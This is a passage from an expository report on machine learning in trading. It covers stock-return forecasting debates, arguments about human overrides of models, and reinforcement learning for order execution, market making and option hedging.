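Forecasts with an R² of only 0.40% can still be useful because an investor can apply them to thousands of stocks at once. Each month, one test portfolio bought the 10% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the 10% with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.35 when a neural network made the predictions, compared with 0.61 for the three-predictor regression. A ratio of 1.35 over 30 years gives a t-statistic of about 7.4, which is far too high to be plausibly due to luck. The strong claim that markets give programs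 nothing to learn from is therefore wrong, at least for comparing one stock with another.

How much of this an investor could have kept is less certain. Israel and colleagues, who include one of the study's authors, call the gains "evolutionary, not revolutionary". They point out that the three-predictor benchmark is simpler than what most professionals use, and that the results leave out trading costs. A sophisticated model is likely to find its extra predictability in stocks that are expensive to trade, because opportunities that are cheap to exploit don't last.

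Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) confirmed much of this in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*. When they excluded the smallest companies and those in financial distress, profits from deep-learning forecasts shrank considerably, and reasonable trading costs reduced them further. But they found that the forecasts had remained useful in recent years, so competition had not removed the whole advantage.

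Another problem is hindsight, since an investor in 1987 did not know which signals academics would later make famous. *Real Time ML* (2024) avoids this by mechanically generating a large universe of signals from company accounts and letting the program find the useful ones. Its strategies still made money, but considerably less than those in earlier studies that started from a hand-picked list of signals. So part of the success of machine learning in this field came from people choosing its inputs.

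### More parameters than observations

In 2020, Israel and colleagues, including Kelly, called attempts to forecast returns with extremely flexible models "typically doomed from the outset". By 2024, Kelly had changed his mind. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. Kelly's 2025 slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, advise analysts to use as many parameters as they can compute.

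Their main test forecasts the monthly return of the whole American stock market with 15 familiar predictors, such as dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and last month's return. The procedure has three steps:

1. Combine the 15 predictors with random weights and put the result through a sine or cosine wave, which produces one new "feature". Repeat with new random weights until there are up to 12,000 features.
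2. Fit a regression that predicts returns from these features, using only the latest 12 months.
3. Forecast the next month's return, hold more of the market when the forecast is higher, and start again a month later.

The largest model has 1,000 parameters for every observation. Textbook theory implies that such a model will predict new data very badly, and this does happen when the numbers of parameters and observations are about equal. Only one set of coefficients then fits the past perfectly, and it tends to include enormous ones because it has to match every random movement. With more parameters, many sets fit perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

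Suppose the model has to fit a single return of 1. With one feature, also equal to 1, the coefficient must be 1. With 100 such features, a coefficient of 0.01 on each fits just as well. If every feature is randomly +1 or −1 in a later month, the one-feature model forecasts either +1 or −1, while the 100-feature model's forecasts typically stay within about 0.1 of zero. The bigger model's forecasts vary less, and it can also approximate complicated relationships that a small model would miss. Modellers often add a penalty on large coefficients, a method called ridge regression, which makes the forecasts vary even less.

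According to Kelly, the most complex models had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Their alpha, the part of the return that holding the market doesn't explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) notes that in these data the benefit of adding parameters stops growing at around 50 parameters per observation.

### A dispute over twelve months of data

The findings set off a clash among Wall Street's quantitative traders and leading academics, according to Bloomberg's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025). Nagel (2025) raises the most damaging objection in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. He shows that when parameters outnumber observations, the forecast is just a weighted average of the returns in the training data, with more weight on months whose predictors are more like today's. Predictors such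 as dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. Similarity also falls when the predictors are volatile, which makes the bets smaller. The 12,000 features therefore amount to a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen, with smaller positions in turbulent times.

Nagel wrote down a simple rule of this kind:

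forecast = constant × (12 × latest monthly return + 11 × the one before + … + 1 × the oldest) ÷ (78 × average variance of the predictors)

The simple rule, with weights running from 12 down to 1, had an alpha with a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the complex model. The complex model's figure is a little lower than in Kelly's slides because Nagel did not rescale the returns. When he controlled for the simple rule, the complex model's t-statistic fell to 0.9.

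Nagel tested whether the complex model had discovered momentum in the data, which would be an achievement. He altered the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. A model that learned from its data should have started betting on reversals, but the complex model kept betting on momentum and lost money. He also scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about returns while keeping their slow movement and changing volatility, and the strategy did nearly as well as before.

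*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler description. The original model has no constant term, so it can't directly forecast the average past return. When Guo, Huang and colleagues added one and centred the features on zero, the forecasts became almost the same as the average return over the previous 12 months. Portfolios based on the two had correlations of 0.96 or more at the original study's preferred penalty on large coefficients. When they used the data to set the penalty, it came out at the highest permitted value in 48% of months, which in effect switches the features off.

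The results also depend heavily on the period:

| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, with constant term | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Since 1975, buying and holding the index would have earned a better return for the risk taken than using the model. Guo and colleagues also paired each month's returns with predictors from randomly chosen other periods. About two-thirds of these mismatched models had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real one.

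In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud maintain that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. A set of Korean seminar slides titled *Virtue of Complexity* (2025) lists their main replies. They left out the constant term on purpose, so that the model wouldn't just learn the well-known momentum effect. They call Nagel's rule a "distillation" of the complex model, meaning a summary that could be written only after the model existed. They consider it unsurprising that the model fails when a critic changes the returns but not the predictors. When they ran the model on fake predictors that moved like the real ones but had nothing to do with returns, its forecasting power disappeared.

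That last reply matters most, because it contradicts Nagel's finding that scrambled predictors work nearly as well as real ones. The two sides scrambled them differently, so both results may be correct. The test by Guo and colleagues supports Nagel, although its model included the constant term that Kelly and Malamud reject. The reply about distillation is weaker. Momentum was well known long before 2024, and a method that bets on it whether or not it exists has not learned it from the data.

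Other critics attacked the statistics. Nagel reports that when Buncic averaged the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance, complexity stopped helping. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model, which seems fair. Cartea, Jin and Shi found that errors in the predictors can cancel the benefit of complexity, and the reply was that enough added noise will break any model. Fallahgoul used information theory to argue that nobody could learn complicated relationships from such small samples.

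The theorems on the two sides are compatible. Kelly and colleagues assume that the predictors contain some information, spread across many features, and prove that a large model extracts more of it. Guo and colleagues prove that if the predictors contain none, the best large model shrinks to a plain average. Only data can show which case describes the American stock market, and the record since 1975 favours the second, at least for these 15 predictors and a 12-month window. Forecasts that compare thousands of stocks are better supported. Even Nagel allows that a model may learn more from a short history when it covers many companies.

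### A signal that nobody can find

A model's failure to forecast returns doesn't prove that they are unpredictable. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, try to calculate how much predictability a shortage of data conceals. A model with many parameters inevitably fits some of the noise in its training data, which makes its later forecasts worse. The size of this damage, L, depends only on the predictors and the method, so one can work it out without knowing the true pattern. Then

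true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) ÷ (1 + L)

A hypothetical model with an L of 0.5 should score about −50% out of sample if returns are pure noise, and the formula then gives a lower bound of zero. If the model scores −20% instead, it is still useless for trading, but it has done better than it should on pure noise. The lower bound is then (−0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or 20%.

For the American stock market, Chen and colleagues estimate that a forecaster who knew the true pattern would have a monthly R² of at least 20%, whereas the best existing models reach 1% or 2%. If they are right, the data explanation holds in an extreme form. The goal is precise and the pattern is strong, but there is too little historical data for anyone to find it. Competition would not remove the pattern, because nobody could trade on it.

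The estimate is hard to believe at face value. Bryzgalova (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, a conference discussion of the paper, explains the bound as a correction for how much a model overfits. The bound's proof assumes that the unpredictable part of returns is equally variable in every month, but real markets have calm years and turbulent ones. The method passed one check, on changes in the interest rate of American Treasury bills. It implied that at least 10% of the variation in these changes was predictable, and a more flexible model then predicted 10% of it. For the stock market, no model has come close to predicting 20%.

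## Three views of what people should do

A program may trade badly because its goal is incomplete or it has too little data. Either way, its owner has to decide how much to interfere, and people give three different answers.

Some people think a person should decide, or at least have a veto, wherever nobody can describe the goal or the situation to a computer. A pension trustee may know that members would never forgive a certain kind of loss, and a trader may hear something that isn't among the model's inputs. On this view, the program is useful for producing recommendations quickly.

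Others hold that people should build the system carefully and change it between trades, after testing the change, but shouldn't cancel a trade because it looks wrong. Jim Simons, who founded the hedge fund firm Renaissance, said in a magazine profile that he "never overrode the model" (quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The New Yorker Profiles Jim Simons*). He did try to improve it, and years after retiring he suggested simplifying the historical data behind one of the firm's algorithms, though the idea didn't work.

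The third view is that a human veto is mostly a pretence, because nobody can review decisions a machine makes in milliseconds. People should instead set limits in advance on how much the system may trade, hold and lose, and then watch the results.

### The broken leg

The best-known argument for a human veto comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* began the modern research on formulas and experts. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would ignore the formula. Its builders left out broken legs because they are rare, and past data would probably contain too few to measure their effect.

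A trading program might buy shares that have dropped sharply, because such shares usually recover a little. If it starts buying shares in a company whose finance director has just confessed to inventing the profits, a person who has read the confession should cancel the order.

These examples are persuasive because the fact is certain, its effect is nearly certain, and the formula has no data on it. Most of the evidence that tempts traders to intervene is much weaker, such as a rumour or a price chart that resembles one from 2008. Traders also face the difficulty, which the professor's doctor didn't, that others may have already acted on the news.

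### People with private signals

Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, work out mathematically when people's extra knowledge is enough to beat AI. Their model, which they presented in July, has a single asset whose true value is drawn afresh in every round, and four kinds of trader:

- Noise traders buy and sell at random, so the others can profit from them.
- "Cursed" people each receive a private signal, which is the true value plus a random error. They use it correctly, but draw no conclusions from the price about what other people know.
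- Strategic people receive private signals and also learn from the price. The simplest of them assume that all other people are cursed, the next level assume that the other strategic people reason in that simple way, and so on up to full rationality.
- AI traders receive no private signals. They try out rules for how much to buy at each price, and reinforcement learning steers them towards the rules that have earned the most.

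Everyone except the noise traders tries to maximise

profit = (value − price) × quantity − ½ × γ × quantity²

where γ sets how expensive it is to trade in bulk. The best quantity is the trader's estimate of the value, minus the price, divided by γ. With γ at 1 and a price of 0.4, a person whose signal implies a value of 1 buys 0.6. An AI trader that has learned that the value averages 0.5 at this price buys 0.1.

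Dou and colleagues prove that the AI traders, although they start with different rules, end up trading as a fully rational person without a private signal would, provided they keep exploring, learn gradually and don't disturb the market too much in the process. Since they all arrive at the same rule, each one's profit shrinks towards zero as their number grows. Fully rational people always earn more than the AI traders because they have private signals and can also learn from the price.

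Cursed people earn less than the AI traders when the price is a more accurate guide to the asset's value than one person's signal. The price combines many signals, so individual errors cancel out, but noise traders distort it. In the theorems, σz, σv and σM are the standard deviations of noise trading, the true value and the signal error, and ψ is the proportion of traders who are informed people. If σz is above ψσv ÷ 2γ, the price is always the worse guide and even cursed people earn more than the AI traders. If σz is below the same expression with only cursed people counted in ψ, the AI traders earn more, but only when σM is neither very small nor very large.

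A simplified case shows why. Let 60% of the traders be cursed people and 40% AI, with σv and γ both equal to 1. Noise trading then has to be below 0.3 for AI to have any chance, so let it be 0.1. The model's equations give

error of a value inferred from the price = γσz ÷ (ψ × weight)

where the weight, σv² ÷ (σv² + σM²), is how strongly people act on their signals.

| Error in each person's signal | Error of a value inferred from the price | Who earns more |
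|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | Cursed people |
| 1 | 0.33 | AI traders |
| 10 | 17 | Cursed people |

AI wins only when people's signals are neither excellent nor terrible, because people with excellent signals don't need the price, and people with terrible signals hardly act on them, which leaves almost nothing in the price for the AI to learn. In this example the range in which AI wins is fairly wide, running from signal errors of about 0.17 to 5.8, although Dou and colleagues describe it as narrow. It shrinks as noise trading increases and disappears when noise trading reaches 0.3.

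Goldstein, one of the model's four creators, told a European Central Bank conference this year that early theory suggests people may keep an advantage in many cases. That result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI traders have no private information. The researchers assumed this to isolate what a system can learn from prices, but real systems also read company accounts, news and clients' orders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied AI traders that did have such information and found that they earned more than they would have in a competitive market. The newer theorems are therefore better evidence that private information is valuable than that human judgement is.

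The model is also relevant to the dispute about goals and data. Its AI traders have an exact goal and unlimited time to learn in a market whose patterns never change. They still earn less than well-informed people because they lack an input, as Meehl's formula did. In such cases, the best remedy is sometimes to supply the missing input.

### Formulas against experts

People who would leave the system alone can cite seventy years of research. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the experts' information. A later review covered 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the formulas did better in 63 of these studies,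 the experts did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes one of the studies closest to finance, in which loan officers tried to pick out the 30 companies in a group of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The loan officers were 74% accurate, compared with 82% for a formula.

Formulas owe much of their advantage to consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a regression to the diagnoses that each of 29 clinicians had made from patients' personality test scores. On new cases, the regression was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It had no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

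Dawes and colleagues found that experts who were shown a formula's answer and allowed to adjust it did worse than the formula alone in the few settings where researchers had tried this. In one experiment, participants had to choose which of two baseball players had won an award, and the experimenters told them that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. On average, neither group scored as well as it would have by always following the rule.

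Most of the exceptions involve people with extra information. Doctors who had examined their patients in intensive care predicted outcomes better than a scoring system did, although a later version of the system outperformed them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of American bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, cautions that this kind of evidence comes from only 62 judges.

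This research is suggestive at best for trading. The review of 136 studies left out outcomes that weren't about people, such as horse races and the weather, which would presumably rule out share prices. All of these studies also needed an agreed measure of success to judge which predictions were better, so they can't establish what to do when people disagree about the goal. A formula may predict a pension fund's returns better than its trustees do, but the trustees would still have to decide how much risk their members should bear.

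### When a hunch deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein studied fire commanders whose intuition saved lives. They had expected to disagree, but they both accepted two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who senses that a baby is about to fall ill meets both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first because competition soon removes any reliable public cue.

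Kahneman and Klein think individual share prices are close to unpredictable. They add that where only weak patterns exist, a formula can use them better than a person can because it is more consistent. This fits the small but real success of machine learning in comparing thousands of stocks. They also warn that expertise in one task can create false confidence in another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap.

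Traders who execute orders or make markets all day can more easily develop sound intuition, because they see results within minutes. But the quick feedback that trains a person also produces plenty of data for a program. People then have the smaller role of noticing when something is unusual, which Klein considers a mark of real expertise.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using a formula include a measurable criterion, many similar cases and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. A badly specified objective violates the first condition, while scarce or outdated data violate the others. They still want people to supervise any formula that replaces human judgement, partly so that someone notices when the environment changes.

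### Why people give up on good models

People also override models for bad reasons. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants predicted the success of MBA students from their applications, then chose whether to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The model's forecasts correlated at 0.53 with the real results, and the participants' at 0.16. In another task, on airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

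Across the five studies, 83% of those who watched both the model and a person make forecasts saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing a person make larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on that person.

This aversion isn't universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The findings can be reconciled, since participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies also had more confidence in the model than in people until they saw it make mistakes. This is a problem for trading, where even a very profitable model may be wrong almost half the time.

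### What an override has to achieve

Suppose a model is right on 53% of its bets, and each bet wins or loses one unit. In 100 typical bets it wins 53 and loses 47, so a person who cancels all of them gives up 6 units. If the person instead finds 100 bets on which the model would be right only 45 times, those bets would have lost 55 − 45 = 10 units, and cancelling them gains 10. In general,

gain from cancelling 100 bets = 100 − 2 × (number the model would have got right)

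Cancelling 100 of the model's bets raises profit only if the model would have been right on fewer than 50 of them. Bets on which it is worse than usual can still be worth keeping. If it would have been right on 51, cancelling all 100 costs 2 units.

In practice, a person will cancel some typical bets along with the bad ones. If the bad bets are right 45% of the time, they must make up more than 6 ÷ (6 + 10), or 37.5%, of all cancellations for the person to improve the results.

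Checking whether someone has this skill is slow. By the usual standard of two standard errors, it takes about 400 cancelled bets to distinguish a 45% success rate from 50%. A manager who cancels one bet a week would need nearly eight years, and somebody would have to record what every cancelled bet would have earned.

One large loss changes the sum completely. Suppose that one of the 47 losing bets in a typical 100 would have lost 50 units instead of 1. The model's result is then

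53 − 46 − 50 = −43

The person who cancelled all 100 bets is 43 units better off, although the other 99 would have made money overall. Someone who cancels 100 typical bets a year and avoids one such disaster in eight years gains 43 units that year and loses 6 in each of the other seven, or 42 in total, and so finishes one unit ahead.

This is the best argument for a veto, but it works only if the person cancels the right bet. Someone who cancels a tenth of all bets at random will, on average, fail to prevent nine disasters out of ten. The manager may also look foolish for seven years, and even afterwards, avoiding one disaster is weak evidence of skill, because it may have been luck. The model's record is no better as evidence, because it may not include the disaster, as with the seller of crash insurance who had 59 good months.

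A compromise is to allow small overrides. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A fund that let its manager trim any position by up to a tenth would lose at most 0.6 units on 100 typical bets and might stop the manager from abandoning the model. But trimming the disastrous bet by a tenth would save only 5 of the 50 units.

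### Too fast to review

When the size of each position is limited, the person's job is to choose the limit. A limit can reduce the loss from a disaster even if nobody foresees it. If it held the worst loss in the example to 10 units, the 100 bets would lose 3 units in total instead of 43.

Fast systems leave hardly any alternative. Suppose a program sends 500,000 orders a day. A person who checked one every ten seconds for eight hours would get through 2,880, or about 0.6% of them. Checking them all would take 174 people, and ten seconds would still be far too long for an order whose price is valid for a fraction of a second.

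Slower systems give people time to check orders, though they may not check them carefully. Kahneman and Klein cite experiments in which operators became more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm was in charge, an effect called automation bias. These experiments weren't about trading, but a supervisor who has approved a thousand sensible orders in a row may also stop reading them closely.

Watching outcomes works well only when there are many of them. If the model's success rate falls from 53% to 50%, it takes about 1,100 bets for the drop to reach two standard errors. A market maker with 10,000 trades a day would have that many within an hour or so, but a fund that places one bet a month would need over 90 years. The fund does have time to discuss each bet, so a veto is at least practical there.

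Limits also depend on someone imagining what could go wrong. Klein's "premortem" is meant to help with this. Before a project begins, team members imagine that it has ended in disaster and spend two minutes writing down the reasons. A trading desk that did this might think of a duplicated order or a faulty price feed, and set a limit for each.

Misconduct is harder to catch with limits. A program that manipulates prices by placing orders that it will cancel before they trade could stay within every limit on size, price and losses, and its profits would look excellent. People still have to decide that such manipulation is a bad outcome and find a way to measure it.

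## Order execution, market making and hedging: results where the goal is clear

Order execution has the clearest goal of the five jobs and some of the most plentiful data, so programs should do well at it. Brokers have long used programs to execute orders, and these programs don't have to involve learning. In 1999 two researchers turned the goal into a formula with an exact solution, and learning systems still have to prove better than that solution.

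### A schedule from a formula

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, consider a trader who must sell X shares over N periods. The trader sells nₖ shares in period k and has xₖ left to sell after it.

1. Divide market impact into two parts. Selling n shares in one period lowers the price received for those shares by ηn, and the price recovers by the next period. This is temporary impact. Each share sold also lowers the price by γ for the rest of the sale, which is permanent impact.
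2. Add up the expected cost. Fees and most of the permanent impact cost the same on any schedule. The part that depends on timing is (η − γ/2) × (n₁² + n₂² + …), which is smallest when all the sales are equal.
3. Add up the risk. Only unsold shares are exposed to price changes, so the variance of the cost is σ² × (x₁² + x₂² + …), where σ is the standard deviation of the price change in one period.
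4. Choose the schedule that minimises expected cost + λ × variance. The risk weight λ expresses how much the owner dislikes uncertainty.
5. Set the derivative for each x to zero. The result is nₖ − nₖ₊₁ = A × xₖ, where A = λσ² ÷ (η − γ/2).

Each sale is therefore larger than the next, by an amount proportional to the shares still at risk. The number of shares left after k periods is

xₖ = X × sinh(κ(N − k)) ÷ sinh(κN)

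where sinh(z) is (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) ÷ 2, and κ is the number for which e^κ + e^(−κ) = 2 + A.

Suppose the order is for 10,000 shares at $50, to be sold over four hours. The price typically moves $0.50 an hour, every 1,000 shares sold in an hour lower that hour's price by 5 cents, and there are no fees or permanent impact. With a risk weight of 0.0001, A is 0.0001 × 0.25 ÷ 0.00005 = 0.5, which makes e^κ exactly 2. After the first hour the trader should still hold

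10,000 × (2³ − 2⁻³) ÷ (2⁴ − 2⁻⁴) ≈ 4,941 shares

| | Risk weight 0 | Risk weight 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in hour 1 | 2,500 | 5,059 |
| Sold in hour 2 | 2,500 | 2,588 |
| Sold in hour 3 | 2,500 | 1,412 |
| Sold in hour 4 | 2,500 | 941 |
| Expected cost | $1,250 | $1,758 |
| Standard deviation of cost | $4,677 | $2,777 |

The cautious owner pays about $508 more on average to reduce the standard deviation by 41%. Which schedule is right depends on λ, and Almgren and Chriss accept that choosing λ is partly subjective. Even the clearest goal in trading therefore contains the same kind of unobservable number as the portfolio formulas. A poor choice does less harm here, though, because even selling everything in the first hour would cost $5,000, or 1% of the order.

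If prices move at random, a trader has no reason to change the schedule during the day. Almgren and Chriss also calculated what a trader could gain by reacting when one price movement helps to predict the next. With parameters based on a stock that trades five million shares a day, the gain was between $19 and $2,571 a day. It didn't grow with the size of the order, so it is tiny for someone selling $50 million of shares. *Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this reasoning. A learned policy beat the Almgren-Chriss schedule when price movements were correlated, and reproduced it when they weren't.

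### Learning the same task

Real prices are not quite random, and impact is not a straight line. Reinforcement learning lets a program discover a schedule without anyone writing down equations for either. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an order to sell 100,000 shares within an hour:

- The state is what the program knows at each moment, including the shares and minutes left, the price, recent volatility and the orders waiting in the market.
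- The action is the number of shares to sell now.
- The reward is the price received − λ₁ × market impact − λ₂ × inventory risk.

The program trains on many simulated sales. In Risk.net's *Machine learning could solve optimal execution problem*, Ritter says the attraction is that the reward can include every cost, from commissions to the trader's own effect on the price. But somebody still has to choose the two λs. Standard reinforcement learning maximises only the average total, so a program will ignore risk unless its reward includes a risk penalty. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of writing that penalty, with the Almgren-Chriss model as the benchmark.

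Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns ran the first large experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (2006). They chose the problem partly because its objectives are "precisely specified". They used 18 months of detailed order records for Amazon, Qualcomm and NVIDIA shares, training the program on the first 12 months and testing it on the last six. The program had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares in two or eight minutes. At each step it chose a price and offered all its remaining shares at that price. At the deadline it had to accept whatever the market would pay for any shares left.

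That deadline makes the learning efficient. The cost of running out of time is known, so the program can work backwards, finding the best action one step before the deadline, then two steps before, and so on. It can also reuse each moment in the records for every combination of time and shares left. Even before this reuse, a year of data contained about 45,000 two-minute episodes, whereas a forecaster gets twelve monthly returns.

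The comparison strategy placed the whole order at one well-chosen price, waited, and sold any remaining shares at the deadline. When the learned program used only the time and number of shares left, it reduced trading costs by 27% to 35% relative to this strategy. Adding information about the market increased the reduction to 50% or more. The learned policy was also easy to understand, because it accepted worse prices as time ran out.

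Better forecasts don't always produce better trades. In one case, the imbalance between the number of shares buyers and sellers were offering to trade helped predict costs, but adding it to the program's state improved performance by only 0.13%, because the best action was the same whatever the imbalance was.

Nevmyvaka and colleagues chose their comparison strategy because most traders watch many stocks and can't keep revising one order, so it roughly represents a busy person. The later experiments compare programs with other programs, so they provide little evidence on whether a machine beats a human trader. The 2006 tests also had a limitation because they ran on historical orders. The program's trades used up offers in the simulated market, but other traders couldn't notice a large seller and react.

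### How large the gains are now

The best-documented recent test is by de Witt and Pakkanen (2026), in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*. They built a simulator from minute-by-minute data on more than 400 American stocks in 2022, trained on the first nine months and tested on 4,900 artificial orders worth about $21 billion. The costs below are relative to the price when each order began. They are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent:

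| Way of scheduling the order | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Equal slices over time (TWAP) | 7.01 |
| Slices that follow the usual daily pattern of volume (VWAP) | 5.23 |
| Fixed share of actual volume | 4.07 |
| Simpler neural network | 3.78 |
| Random variation in pace | 3.77 |
| Convolutional neural network | 2.13 |

The best network saved 3.1 basis points compared with VWAP, or about $1,350 on an average order of $4.4 million. But the random program saved almost half as much. It traded in proportion to actual volume and adjusted its pace to finish on time, so part of the apparent gain from learning came from the framework around the network. The simpler network did no better than the random program. The best network beat it by 1.64 basis points, but the averages have standard errors of about 0.9, and de Witt and Pakkanen report significance only against the three standard schedules.

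The same study contains a test of the data explanation. De Witt and Pakkanen also bred specialist programs, all with the same objective, for nine combinations of volatility and liquidity. Three specialists, all for stocks with medium or high liquidity, improved on the best network by 8% to 10%. All three specialists for the least liquid stocks did worse than it, in one case by 30%. They blame overfitting where training orders were sparse, although market impact may also be harder to simulate in those stocks.

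Other recent studies also favour learning. *TT-DAC-PS* (Zaznov and Badii, 2026) combined order-book data for ten American stocks with the Almgren-Chriss impact model, and its learner had a lower average shortfall than TWAP, VWAP and the Almgren-Chriss schedule. Zakaria, Krauss and colleagues (2026), a team that includes BlackRock staff, report beating TWAP and VWAP in American shares in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution*. *RL-Exec* (2025) reports similar success in selling bitcoin, using data from January 2020 for training and from February for testing.

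The result can depend on which other traders are in the simulated market. In *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner convincingly beat trading in equal slices among 2,000 artificial traders who acted at random, but not among six who followed price trends. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) tested two learning algorithms on five-minute sales. One beat every benchmark, while the other became unstable late in training when strategic traders were present.

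There is much less evidence from live orders, and De Witt and Pakkanen write that their own results are "not predictions of live execution". RBC, a Canadian bank, runs a reinforcement-learning system called Aiden for its clients. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, a Risk.net report, says Aiden is live for shares and planned for currencies and interest-rate products. RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival* says that one version uses more than 300 data inputs and reduces slippage, the gap between the price at the start of an order and the price obtained. This shows that a bank trusts the method with real orders, but the claim of lower costs comes from the seller. A convincing test would assign similar client orders at random to Aiden and to an older algorithm.

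### Market making

A market-making program observes its holdings and market prices, then chooses how far above and below the current price to quote. Its reward is usually its trading profit minus a penalty for holding too much stock. Data are as plentiful as in execution. Nevmyvaka and colleagues listed market making among other "precisely-defined" problems, but profit alone does not account for the duty not to manipulate prices.

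The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker here. Ma (2025), in *Myopic Optimality*, cites a test on ten securities in which a reinforcement-learning market maker's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though that sample is too small to rule out a modest profit. Ma also favours a rival method that chooses the best trade for the next period only, so he or she may not have selected studies neutrally.

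A profit near zero is nevertheless what one would expect from a mediocre market maker. Suppose a program buys at $49.99 and sells at $50.01, and so earns 1 cent a share on an ordinary trade. If one trade in ten is with someone who knows that the price is about to move 10 cents against the program, the average profit is

$0.01 − 0.1 × $0.10 = 0

The program can raise its profit only by recognising informed traders or by quoting wider spreads, which send customers to competitors. Stating the goal better would solve neither problem. More data could help the program recognise informed traders, if they leave any trace in it.

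Past records are also a poor guide to how traders would have responded to quotes that nobody made. They show who traded at $50.01, but not who would have traded at $50.02. Researchers therefore use artificial markets such as ABIDES, the simulated exchange in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A program can practise there indefinitely, but it learns to trade with the artificial customers its builders gave it, not real ones.

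### Hedging options

To delta hedge call options it has sold on 100,000 shares, a bank might begin by holding 50,000 of the shares. The option's delta, here 0.5, is how much its value changes when the share price moves by $1. If the price rises and delta becomes 0.55, the bank buys another 5,000 shares. At a trading cost of 2 cents a share, the adjustment costs $100, so the bank has to decide how far its holding may differ from the number of shares delta implies before it trades again.

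In "deep hedging", a neural network makes this decision. Its inputs are market data and the current holding, and its output is a new holding. It is trained on many simulated price paths to reduce a chosen measure of risk in the final profit or loss, after trading costs.

The goal is to lose little and predictably. If the share price moves at random and the bank received a fair price for the option, hedging can't produce a profit on average:

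expected profit = −expected trading costs

Ma therefore concludes that deep hedging mainly narrows the range of outcomes and reduces the worst losses, while the average result is still a small loss. This is useful, but simpler methods do it too. In one study that Ma cites, reinforcement learning had no material advantage over delta hedging for barrier options, which come into force or expire when the price crosses a set level. A more robust version made extreme losses steadier but didn't consistently beat well-tuned methods that look one period ahead. Another study's apparent profit included fees paid by the broker's clients.

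These results suggest that a clear goal can reduce the need for learning. When people can write the problem down exactly, they can often solve it or come close, which leaves a learning system little to add. The results don't count against automation, since delta hedging is itself a rule a computer can follow.

### A target that left out the fees

An objective can look clear only because the people who set it left something out. In *The Red Queen's Trap*, Chen (2025) examines "Galaxy Empire", a population of 500 programs that traded cryptocurrencies using forecasts from neural networks. Programs that made profitable trades survived longer and reproduced. The system's annualized return was over 300% in validation, but it lost more than 70% of its capital in a four-and-a-half-hour live simulation.

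The networks had learned to predict only whether a price would rise or fall, without accounting for the size of the move or the cost of trading. Buying and then selling cost 0.08% in fees, but the movements the networks found were often about 0.05%. On a $10,000 position, a correct forecast of a move that size earned $5 before $8 in fees, for a net loss of $3.

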